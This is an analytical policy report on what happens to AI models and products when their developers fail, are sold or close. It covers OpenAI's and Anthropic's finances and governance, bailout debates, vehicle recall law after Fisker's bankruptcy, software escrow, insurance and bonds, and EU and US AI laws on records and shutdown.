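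Developers rarely remove models from their software, even when nothing prevents it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from open-source projects that used published models. The set of models changed in 14.4% of the pairs, and the set of software libraries, the ready-made code that programs rely on, changed in 38.1%. Part of that gap exists because more than a third of the library changes were version updates, a category the study didn't have for models. But updates don't explain the difference in removals. Only 8.2% of the projects' release series ever dropped a model, while 35.5% dropped a library.

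Of the 328 model changes for which developers gave a reason, only 12 followed the retirement of a model or feature, and 11 followed an update by the publisher or to related software. This does not show that developers ignored retirements and updates, because few of the models may have been retired or updated. More often, developers added models to gain a new function or to test what they already had. As a result, a typical project whose collection of models grew ended up with twice as many as it had started with, which left more models for somebody to monitor.

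Banyongrakkul and colleagues show that developers seldom remove models, but they don't show that removing one would be difficult. If a model's developer closed, a company that had customised the model heavily would probably need longer to replace it. A company that sends ordinary requests to an unmodified model might replace it in weeks. One that has fine-tuned a model on years of its own data would have to repeat the fine-tuning on a new model and test everything that relies on it. It could do this much faster if it had kept its training examples and tests in good order.

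### Maintenance by users

Open weights have an advantage when a developer leaves. If a closed model's developer shuts down, nobody can repair the model or even run it unless a successor obtains the files. The people who protested against the retirement of GPT-4o could only ask OpenAI to bring it back. If its weights had been public, some could have run it themselves or paid someone else to. If the licence allows it, users of an open-weight model can also convert an unsafe file, retrain the model, add a filter or correct the documentation without asking anyone's permission. Former Embodied staff gave owners of the Moxie robot a similar option when they released OpenMoxie.

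It is much less clear how often users take this opportunity. The owners of the classifier's four converted descendants did, using the safer format without waiting for the publisher. Castaño, Franch and colleagues also found automated accounts among the most frequent contributors on Hugging Face. One of them, SFconvertbot, does large-scale maintenance on other people's models by offering publishers a copy of their model in the Safetensors format. But the publisher normally has to accept the new file before it becomes part of the model's main version, which a publisher who has left will not do.

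Some models have many contributors. BLOOM, a large language model which an international group of researchers built, had 22. But they worked on it from the start, so their work does not show that outsiders will maintain a model after its makers have gone. Nobody seems to have collected the evidence needed to show that, which would mean taking a sample of models whose publishers had closed or deleted their accounts, finding the surviving copies, and recording whether anyone had published a corrected version and how many users had switched to it.

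Popular models probably have the best chance of being repaired. Thousands of companies may want to repair a widely used language model, and one engineer's correction can serve them all. A model that reads one kind of medical scan for a few clinics is less likely to attract a volunteer, although a fault in it could do more harm to each person it affects.

A model that only volunteers look after is still orphaned, as OpenMoxie is. But a business that runs a copy for paying customers may have engineers who can retrain the model and a contract, or in some cases a law, that requires it to keep the service safe. Its copy then has a maintainer even if the original publisher is gone, though an identical copy in a hobbyist's app still has none.

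## Whether the largest AI developers could fail or be sold

OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on servers and keep the weights private. If either company failed, its best models would stop running unless a successor obtained the weights and could pay for the computers. Embodied, which made the Moxie robot, closed because one investor pulled out. OpenAI and Anthropic can raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, but they plan to spend several times what they have.

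### Earnings, cash and commitments

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Latest quarterly operating result | Adjusted loss of $10.9 billion (third quarter) | Profit of $974 million (second quarter) |
| Cash | About $25 billion at the end of 2025, then a $122 billion funding round | $131.7 billion at the end of June 2026, then about $79 billion from its stock market listing |
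| Computing plans and commitments | About $600 billion by 2030 | $750 billion to $800 billion |

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). That figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, and an operating loss differs from cash spent, as 金融界 notes, drawing on the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). If the whole loss were cash, the $122 billion OpenAI raised early in the year would cover about 11 such quarters. OpenAI's plan to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030 (杨, *OpenAI财务数据*, 2026) would use up that money much sooner unless revenue keeps growing quickly.

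OpenAI and Anthropic are further from collapse than their largest reported losses suggest. OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, as Zitron (2026) first reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Most of that was a one-off accounting charge from the company's change of legal structure, according to 赵 (2026) in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*. Without that charge and other non-cash items, the loss was about $8 billion. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into its shares. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*.

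Anthropic's greater risk is the computing power it has agreed to buy. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts its commitments to cloud providers at $475 billion or more, and at up to $750 billion with leased chips. Parekh puts the total at about $800 billion. Anthropic must pay much of this regardless of how much its customers use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, around 2% of the cloud commitments alone. Its cash in June and the proceeds of its listing would together cover a little over a quarter of the full commitments. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the rest, and that it expected its growth rate to decline.

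Two days after the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, after revenue rose 45% in the third. Neither company looks likely to run out of money within months, but both depend on growth that may not last as long as their commitments.

### A lower value and a failure to maintain

A large fall in a developer's market value would not by itself stop anyone from repairing a model. Anthropic sold about 956 million of its own shares at $83 each, raising $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Anthropic would still have had the money from the sale if the share price had halved by that evening.

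Keeping existing models running also costs much less than building new ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, while its revenue was $16.3 billion. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 list $7.5 billion for providing its services and $19.2 billion for research and development. On these figures, either company could stop training new models and pay for its servers with what customers already pay.

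Anthropic would find it hard to save money by cutting research for long. Its customers would move to competitors with better models, and it would still have to pay for much of the computing it has ordered. The research budget probably also pays for many of the people who find and correct faults in the models. A developer that cut research could therefore keep its service online while losing much of its ability to fix it.

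Both companies pay staff partly in shares, so a collapse in their share price would give engineers a reason to leave and make it harder to raise money. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore. News like that can worry the investors OpenAI relies on to cover its losses.

### Who would control the models

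In a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the company's managers could reorganise its debts or sell its models, as Character.AI is trying to do. Computing suppliers would probably be among the largest creditors. For Anthropic, Parekh lists about $161 billion of five-year leases for Google's chips, arranged through the chip company Broadcom, and about $115 billion for Google's cloud. Google also invests in Anthropic and builds competing models.

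Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual system of control. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Business partners' shares mostly carry no vote. While Anthropic is solvent, the founders can probably block a takeover they consider unsafe, whatever the price.

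Both safeguards apply to the company, though, and would not bind a buyer of the model weights. A bankruptcy court can approve a sale of assets without a shareholders' vote. The directors could still recommend a careful buyer, but they would have to consider how much the creditors would receive for the models. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which controls its business, would face the same difficulty.

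A struggling developer would most likely leave the market by selling to a larger firm, since several rich companies already hold stakes in AI developers. Anthropic's backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). Almost no one could afford Anthropic at anything near its listing price, so a sale would probably follow a steep fall in its value. Unlike HP, which had no use for the owners of Humane's pin, a buyer of Anthropic or OpenAI would at least want the customers, because it would be paying largely for a service that takes in more than $10 billion a quarter.

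SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, his AI company, in February 2026. xAI was a leading developer but had been spending far more than it earned. The combined company raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI's Grok models thus gained a richer owner and stayed in service. Because Musk controlled both companies, the merger is weak evidence about what happens when a developer's models go to an owner with different views on safety. The merger also made AI one of several businesses within the same company. Kahn lists the company's AI arm among Anthropic's suppliers of computing, which means it now rents capacity to a competitor. An owner that can earn money this way has an alternative to maintaining its own models, much as General Motors had an alternative to robotaxis.

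OpenAI came close to an exit in November 2023 for reasons other than money. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board also approached Anthropic about a merger. Altman returned within five days. If the staff had left, OpenAI would have kept its models and most of its cash but lost nearly everyone who could repair the models. A smaller loss, such as the departure of one safety team, is more likely and harder for outsiders to notice.

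### What partners may do with the models

Microsoft has the clearest published rights. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would run until 2032 and include models made after the arrival of AGI, with safety guardrails. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end earlier. PPC Land reports that these methods did not include the models' weights or the code for running and fine-tuning them, and that Microsoft kept its rights to both. The companies have since amended the agreement, so the details may have changed.

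If OpenAI failed under terms like these, Microsoft would be well placed to keep the models running. It has the computers and many of the customers, and OpenAI paid it about $17.2 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI's revenue that year. American bankruptcy law generally lets a licensee keep using software after the owner goes bankrupt and drops the contract, but the owner does not have to keep supplying updates. Microsoft would have the right to use the models but might not have the people who knew their faults, and its licence would not automatically give it ChatGPT's accounts. OpenAI's announcement did not cover insolvency or require Microsoft to maintain anything if OpenAI could not.

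Much less is public about what Anthropic's partners could do. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites Amazon's quarterly report, which records $8 billion invested in convertible notes, an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and a credit facility. Anthropic can draw on the credit as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and the facility ends 30 months after Anthropic's listing, in May 2029. This funding helps Anthropic pay its bills and makes a sudden failure less likely. It also gives Amazon a strong interest in rescuing Anthropic, but these terms don't require Amazon to do so or give it the model weights.

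### Whether a government would step in

Investors would probably be the first to offer help. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times. The debate about public money began a year earlier, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke of a federal "backstop" for the company's spending on data centres. She soon withdrew the word. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

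Opponents don't trust such assurances. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, says that OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits and loans and offered the government a multibillion-dollar stake. In August 2026 Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urged Democrats not to bail out the industry. Their organisation, the Revolving Door Project, repeated the call on 20 November 2026 in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, which rejects public money "under any circumstance". Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue.

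These critics have a good case against protecting shareholders from their own bets, but saving a company and maintaining its models are separate tasks. A government could let the shareholders lose everything and still pay engineers for a few months to monitor a service that, by OpenAI's count, more than 900 million people use every week. Refusing aid under any circumstances would rule that out. Sacks's argument has a similar gap, because other developers could supply new models in OpenAI's place and still be unable to repair the ones it left behind.

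A government that took control might also weaken the safeguards. Anthropic has refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. If Anthropic were nationalised, the government would no longer need its agreement to remove the restrictions.

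### What the developers have promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter comes closest to a promise to leave the field voluntarily. In it, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The clause could lead to an orderly transfer of staff, methods and lessons to a careful successor. But it concerns a race that OpenAI is losing and doesn't cover insolvency. A creditor could not rely on it, and OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival met the description.

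Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. In the constitution it published for its models in January 2026, it said it would try to keep them beyond that. The firm commitment therefore ends when a buyer or a court would take over. Preserved weights would help a successor investigate an old fault, but the company's creditors could also want to sell them. Anthropic did not say who would hold the weights or be allowed to use them.

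Anthropic's legal purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Its directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so users could not sue if their model lost its maintainer.

Neither company appears to have published a plan for closing down safely. Such a plan would need to specify who keeps the monitoring running, which models are switched off first, and who receives the incident records and the model weights.

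### Whether abandonment is the main danger

The earlier cases suggest that a product is abandoned when it costs more to run than anyone will pay. Claude and ChatGPT are in a much better position than Moxie or the AI Pin because they have paying customers, their developers have rich backers, and competitors would like to own the models. Neither service is likely to keep running with nobody able to repair it. OpenAI's few open-weight models are an exception, since people could keep using their copies whatever happened to the company.

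A forced sale is a more serious concern. The buyer might keep every model online but relax the limits on misuse, or release a model that the previous owner had held back. It could also know less about the models than their makers did. Anthropic warned investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, and that it could lose track of some of its own operations as a result. A buyer that hired only some of the staff would know even less, and might have to ask the models how parts of the system worked.

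Financial pressure could also reduce safety work while a developer stays in business, as it seems to have done at airlines and factories. There are some signs of pressure at OpenAI, which introduced advertising in February 2026 although Altman had once called it a last resort. But OpenAI also halted some of its training for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, during a quarter in which it lost $10.9 billion. This was only one pause, and the company could still raise money, but it shows that heavy losses don't always prevent a costly safety decision.

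Anthropic has little shortage of cash, so lack of money would be a poor explanation if it became less cautious. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a promise to admit outside evaluators regardless of what other developers do, but to slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Competition can explain that position even without a risk of bankruptcy.

Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Even Anthropic could not pay the full damages from such an accident, however many billions it holds. For now, its owners have a strong reason to be careful because they could lose a valuable business. That reason would weaken if the company's value collapsed, even if it could still afford every repair.

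## Laws and contracts that keep someone responsible

A developer's promises to its users usually lapse when it closes or when a court sells its assets. Laws and contracts can last longer. A later repair requires money, technical means, records and someone with a duty to make it, but most laws and contracts secure only one or two of these.

### A recall duty that survives bankruptcy

American vehicle law is unusually direct about what happens when a manufacturer fails. Under section 30120A of the federal transportation code, printed in GovInfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, a carmaker that files for bankruptcy must still tell owners about safety defects and repair them. Congress added the section in 2012 for companies in Chapter 11 and extended it in 2015 to Chapter 7, under which a trustee sells what the company owns. The duty counts as a claim by the US government and takes priority over ordinary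 debts. Its rank against lenders who hold security over the company's assets is less certain.

Fisker, an electric-car start-up, tested the provision when it filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, after shedding about 85% of its staff in six months. Its only model on the road, the Ocean, soon had five recalls. Fisker could fix three with software, but the other two needed a mechanic, because the door handles could stick and a faulty water pump could cut the car's power. Some owners had paid as much as $60,000, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

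Fisker found money for the parts needed for recall repairs but not for the labour, according to a customer notice quoted by InsideEVs. It told owners that they would have to pay for the labour, then that they wouldn't, and then that they would. The Justice Department objected in court that the vehicle safety law "makes no distinction between parts and labor" (quoted in Carscoops' *Fisker Wants Owners To Pay Recall Labor, DOJ Says No Way*). Fisker revised its liquidation plan, and the judge approved it in October. Dnistran (2024) reported in *Fisker Ocean Recall Costs Will Be Covered By The Automaker, Judge Rules* that Fisker's estate would pay for both parts and labour.

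Fisker's bankruptcy plan initially limits the trustee's spending on recalls to $750,000 (Fisker, 2024). A second trustee, whose trust mainly benefits the secured lender, must agree to any increase. The first trustee may stop recall work if the money runs out, or if a repair would expose the trust to liability it cannot insure. The plan also leaves most recall work on about 3,000 unsold cars to American Lease, the New York company that bought them. Excluding those cars, the two mechanical recalls involved up to 9,700 jobs, so the initial limit came to about $77 a job.

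The government's objection therefore won owners a better deal, though not a guarantee. The next table compares four of the recalls.

| Fault | Repair | Cars recalled | Share reported as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of drive power | Software update | 6,864 | 100% by September 2025 |
| Unexpected drop in regenerative braking | Software update | 7,745 | 100% by December 2025 |
| Water pump failure | New pump | 7,545 | 60% by May 2026 |
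| Sticking door handles | Inspection, and new handles if necessary | 8,204 | 60% by May 2026 |

The software repair figures come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V404* (2026) and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V623* (2026). The mechanical repair figures come from *Water pump failure can cause loss of drive power* (2024) and *Door handles can stick and fail to open* (2024), both on a website that republishes the regulator's data. About 3,000 cars still had the old pump, although Fisker had estimated that every car in the recall had the defect (NHTSA, 2024).

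Solvent carmakers also fail to reach many owners, so Fisker's bankruptcy doesn't explain the whole gap. The perfect scores for software are slightly suspicious, because Fisker's side supplied them and they imply that nobody had scrapped, exported or lost a car. But the difference between software and parts is large, and it is encouraging for AI products, which rarely need physical repairs.

Even so, the updates were slow. About half the cars in the drive-power recall had received the repair by the end of 2024, six months after the bankruptcy filing. Fisker had finished the braking update before it announced the braking recall. Its record shows that a failed company can deliver software it has already written, but provides little evidence about whether one can investigate a new fault. The plan provides money only for the five known recalls. The statutory duty also covers defects found later,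 but by then there may be no engineers to repair them and no money left to claim.

A driverless-car company that went bankrupt would have the same recall duty as Fisker. The United States has no comparable duty for chatbots, and one would be hard to write for downloaded models because their publishers cannot reach the copies.

### When a buyer inherits the seller's liabilities

A company keeps its debts and duties when its shares are sold, but a buyer of only its assets, such as the code and the brand, generally doesn't take on its liabilities. American courts make exceptions when the buyer agrees to take them on, when the sale is really a merger, when the buyer is the old firm under another name, or when the parties meant to cheat creditors. A few states, including California, may also hold a buyer responsible for defects in products the old firm sold if the buyer continues the same product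 line.

A bankruptcy court can remove much of that risk by approving a sale "free and clear" of other people's claims, as Character.AI has asked its court to do. General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy is the best-known test of how far this protects a buyer. The old company sold most of its business to a new one that the US Treasury had funded. According to Baker McKenzie, the new company agreed to take responsibility for accidents after the sale and for repairs under existing warranties. The court's sale order was meant to bar all other claims over cars the old company had sold.

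In February 2014 the new GM began recalling cars for faulty ignition switches, many of them in cars built years before the bankruptcy. Owners sued, and an appeals court let them pursue claims over the switches (Justia, *In re Motors Liquidation Co*, 2016). ArentFox Schiff's *“Free and Clear” Asset Sale in GM Bankruptcy Does Not Shield GM* explains that the old GM had known about these claims before the sale, so it owed the owners direct notice and a chance to object. It had given them neither.

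The ruling has limits. The American Bankruptcy Institute points out that the court did not decide whether the new company was liable. General Motors had also carried on much as before under its new owner, so it is unclear whether an unrelated buyer would face the same claims.

This gives a careful buyer a reason to ask for the seller's incident records and to insist that the seller notify the people affected. Both would help preserve the lessons from those incidents after the sale. But the ruling depended on what the seller knew, so a developer that never looked for faults would have fewer people to notify. To avoid rewarding ignorance, a court could require a seller to search its complaints and test results before it sells free of claims.

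"Free and clear" terms mainly cover liabilities from before the sale. The new owner of a chatbot service is responsible for how it operates afterward and can change the service. It is harder to hold a buyer responsible for products the seller has already delivered. The company that bought the rights to the Moxie robot disclaims Embodied's obligations, and HP did not take on Humane's pins. In both cases, a court could order the buyer to pay compensation only if it found an exception to the ordinary rule that a buyer of assets does not take on the seller's liabilities, and compensation would not repair the products.

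Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) found virtually no bankruptcy cases that showed how courts would treat AI assets. The software company Builder.ai filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in 2025, but its case offers little guidance because it mainly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the company's AI.

### Paying for the repair in advance

Financial assurance is money, insurance or a bond that a company arranges in advance so that someone can meet its obligations if it fails. It is the usual answer to the judgment-proof problem, but its usefulness depends heavily on which obligation it covers.

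California requires companies that test or operate driverless cars on its roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. They can use insurance, a bond, or proof that they can cover the cost themselves. This gives injured people some protection if the company closes, but it does not pay for corrections to the software. One bad accident could use up the whole sum. Press reports in 2024 put Cruise's settlement with the woman its car dragged at between $8 million and $12 million.

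Whether insurance covers claims made after a developer closes also depends on the type of policy. Some policies cover any accident that happens while the policy is in force, even if the victim claims years later. Others cover only claims made during that period, so if a company closes and stops paying premiums, later claimants may get nothing. The second type would suit chatbots badly, because a family may not discover the conversations that harmed a child until long afterwards.

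Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than a driver, responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. To get a car authorised, the company must show that it is of good repute, in good financial standing and capable of meeting the authorisation's requirements. The Act leaves the details to regulations, and the government has been planning to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Ministers can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation, after which the cars can't legally drive themselves. This power may be more useful than the entry requirements once a company has run out of money, been sold or closed.

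Argo and Cruise would probably have passed a test of financial standing a month before they closed. Both had rich owners who decided to stop funding them. To guard against this, a regulator would need a binding guarantee from the parent company, since the parent's accounts show only what it could afford.

An earlier British law, from 2018, makes the insurer pay first when an insured self-driving car causes an accident, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to sue a developer that may no longer exist. If the developer had closed, the insurer would bear the loss, so insurers would have good reason to stop covering cars that nobody maintained.

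A fund for repairs would work differently. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 AI devices, and a small repair team with the necessary servers costs $100,000 a month. Guaranteeing three years of repairs after the company closes would cost $3.6 million, or $360 a device, which is a lot for a product that might sell for $800.

The company could instead buy a bond, under which another firm promises to pay if the company fails. If the chance of failure in the coming year were 3%, and the bond firm expected to recover nothing, it would have to charge at least $108,000 for the year, or about $11 a device. But a developer that lasts 24 months on average, as in the simple model of discovery and repair, has a 39% chance of leaving in its first year, so its bond would have to cost about $1.4 million, or $140 a device.

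In the first case of the simple model, about 34 incidents follow the developer's exit on average. The fund would reduce that number to about 14 if it kept a team working at the developer's former speed until the team had made the repair. Most of those 14 would come from defects that nobody had found before the exit, since the team would still need a year on average to discover them.

An orderly shutdown is much cheaper. Three months of full service after the announcement would cost $300,000, or $30 a device, and would give users time to save their data and find a replacement. Switching the devices off at the end would prevent all later incidents. For most hosted products, an orderly shutdown is probably the most a regulator could reasonably ask a small company to guarantee.

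### What nuclear power's funds could and could not cover

Nuclear regulators have the longest experience of making companies save for the cost of closing. The owner of an American reactor must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it will have enough money to dismantle the plant. Most owners pay into a trust they do not control, and the commission reviews the balance at least every two years. If an owner goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot easily reach that money.

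The funds can still fall short because of bad investments or bad estimates. In 2009, after the financial crisis reduced the funds' value, the commission asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up expected shortfalls. Most had decades to do so and could wait for investments to recover or postpone the work. A chatbot company with a faulty product could not wait that long.

Britain's experience was worse. British Energy, which ran most of the country's nuclear power stations, came close to insolvency in 2002, and the government agreed to cover any gap in the fund for dismantling them. Estimates of the cost then rose steeply. In 2022 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that taxpayers had put another £10.7 billion into the fund in two years.

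The nuclear industry can underestimate the cost of dismantling a reactor even though it is closely supervised and knows the job is coming, so an AI developer will struggle to estimate the cost of repairing a fault it has not discovered. Shutting down servers, notifying users and storing records are more like dismantling a reactor, because the company can list the tasks in advance. A fund is more likely to cover those tasks than open-ended repairs.

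The largest AI developers could share the cost of compensating accident victims, as American nuclear reactor owners do. Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available. They note that this speeds up payment to victims but does not limit the possible harm. The act also requires other reactor owners to contribute when the damage from an accident exceeds one operator's insurance. A similar pool among AI developers would keep compensation from depending on whether one company survived. It would also give each developer a reason to object when a rival took risks, although a careless developer would no longer bear the full cost of its own accidents.

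### Code, weights and the right to use them

Escrow is the usual contract for keeping software repairable. The supplier deposits its code with an independent company, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A useful deposit for an AI product would include the model weights, the program that runs them, the instructions for retraining, the safety tests and the records of known faults. If a device accepts only updates digitally signed by the maker, the deposit must also include the signing key, or the customer could not install a repair.

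American bankruptcy law supports such contracts. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a licensee keep using a bankrupt owner's technology, a right Microsoft might need if OpenAI failed. The licensee must keep paying the agreed royalties, and the bankrupt company may not block it from collecting a copy held in escrow.

The protection in section 365(n) helps a hospital that runs a licensed model on its own computers much more than a company that sends requests to a model on someone else's. The company has usually bought a service, with no right to a copy of the model, so it has little or nothing to keep using under that section when the servers stop.

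A developer may also license technology from someone else, and bankruptcy can put that licence at risk. Morgan Lewis explains that courts have sometimes refused to let a bankrupt company transfer a non-exclusive licence without the owner's consent. Courts in several regions also stop the company from keeping such a licence, even if it has no plan to transfer it. The appeals court for Delaware, where both Fisker and Character.AI filed, is one of them. A chatbot's buyer could pay for the app and the brand and then find that it had no right to use the model the app runs on. Contracts can prevent this if the model's owner agrees in advance that the licence may pass to a suitable successor.

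Fisker's liquidation plan shows how many permissions and payments even a simple repair requires. Under the plan, the trustee may use Fisker's software without charge to update cars and complete the recalls, whoever ends up owning the code. American Lease agreed to pay $500,000 a year for five years to keep Fisker's cloud services running, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fisker Gets Bankruptcy Plan Approved After Last-Minute Deal* (2024). Dnistran reports that a volunteer owners' association said it had secured control of the core software, the diagnostic tool and an engineering help desk.

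American Lease made the cloud deal because it needed working software for the thousands of cars it had bought, and other owners benefited too. If Fisker had sold every car to a separate family, nobody would have had the same reason to spend $2.5 million on the servers, and the families would have had to organise themselves within a few months.

A large language model would be harder to keep repairable than a car's software. Anyone who received its weights would need powerful computers to run it, and would also need suitable data and experienced engineers to retrain it. Much of the original training data might belong to other people or contain private conversations. An escrow company can check that the files are complete and that the model runs, but it can't supply the judgment of the people who built the model.

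A customer that depends heavily on a model would do well to test whether someone else could repair it while the developer is still in business. The customer could ask an outside firm to correct a known fault using only the material in escrow. If the firm failed because something was missing, the developer's staff could still supply it.

### Records and warnings

Records are the easiest thing to preserve, and Fisker's recalls show that an official duty to report can outlast the business. NHTSA reminded Fisker that each recall requires eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. The seventh report on the drive-power recall arrived in January 2026, 15 months after the court approved the liquidation plan, and the public can follow that recall only because someone still had to file the figures.

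European and American AI laws differ in how much they provide for a developer that closes.

| Law | What it covers | What it provides for an exit | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | AI systems the Act classes as high-risk | Authorities keep access to the provider's safety documents, on terms each country sets | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Devices and software that connect to other devices or networks | The maker must warn authorities and, as far as possible, users before it closes | 11 December 2027 |
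| California's SB 53 | The most advanced AI models | No specific provision | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The most advanced AI models | None apparent | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The most advanced AI models | None apparent | January 2027 |

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to keep its documents for ten years after it puts the system on the market. These include the technical documentation and a description of how the company manages quality. Each EU country must decide how its authorities will still be able to get the documents if a provider "goes bankrupt or ceases its activity prior to the end of that period" (ai-act-law.eu).

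Countries could meet this requirement in different ways. One might require the provider to deposit copies with a regulator while it is still trading, and another might rely on a liquidator to keep them. The first would be much safer, since a liquidator with no money for storage has little reason to look after old files. Neither approach would oblige anyone to repair the system. The article also doesn't cover model weights or conversation logs as such, and companion chatbots like Character.AI's would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

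The EU has also delayed the requirement. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate.

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A provider based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. The copy may therefore still exist after the provider closes, but it only describes the model, so nobody could use it to run the model.

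The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring a fix. A manufacturer must deal with security weaknesses for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release. The Act's introduction also encourages manufacturers to consider releasing their source code when support ends, to the public or to a firm that will continue the work. These duties concern security, so they would cover a flaw that let strangers listen through a child's robot, but probably not a robot that gave a child bad advice.

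A company that is about to close and can no longer comply must tell regulators before it stops operating. If this rule had applied to Embodied, regulators would have heard about Moxie's closure while the company still had staff and working servers. They could have asked it to finish OpenMoxie first or to hand over its incident records. A fine does little to deter a company with no assets, so compliance depends on managers who want to behave properly or who fear for their reputations.

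The three American state laws focus on developers that are still operating. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, and all developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours, and Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. The state would still hold incident reports after a developer was gone, so they could preserve some lessons. California also requires developers that redact a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. But it does not assign anyone to keep that version if the company dissolves, and none of the three laws appears to require a plan for safely shutting down or selling a model.

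Developers already have to publish safety frameworks, so states would need few other changes to require that each framework include the kind of closing plan that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to lack. Illinois's auditors could then check whether the people named in the plan had agreed to their roles and had the access they needed.

### Small firms, large firms and stored weights

The cost of these requirements would fall hardest on small developers. California's $5 million requirement works out at $500,000 a car for a company testing ten cars, but only $1,250 a car for one with 4,000. The larger fleet will also have far more accidents, so a flat sum is a heavy burden for newcomers and too small for established companies. Regulators could instead set the amount according to the number of users, the seriousness of the possible harm and how easily the company can switch the product off. A start-up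 with a hosted writing assistant might need only enough money to warn its users and shut down its servers.

Large firms would still have some advantage, because complying with any rule takes staff, and firms with safer balance sheets pay less for a bond. This is partly intended, since a company with a 39% chance of leaving within a year puts its customers at risk, and its bond should be priced accordingly. The fault is that the price doesn't depend on whether the company's product is better than the alternatives. A public fund that covered part of the cost for promising small firms would preserve some competition, but it would put taxpayers' money at risk.

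Insurers may also object that nobody can price a disaster that has never happened. They are probably right about the largest harms, as Anthropic's warning to its investors suggests. A shared pool with a limit would at least provide a known sum, though victims would bear any loss above it. The objection is much weaker for shutdowns and repairs of known faults, because an insurer can estimate the cost of six engineers and a set of servers for three months without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

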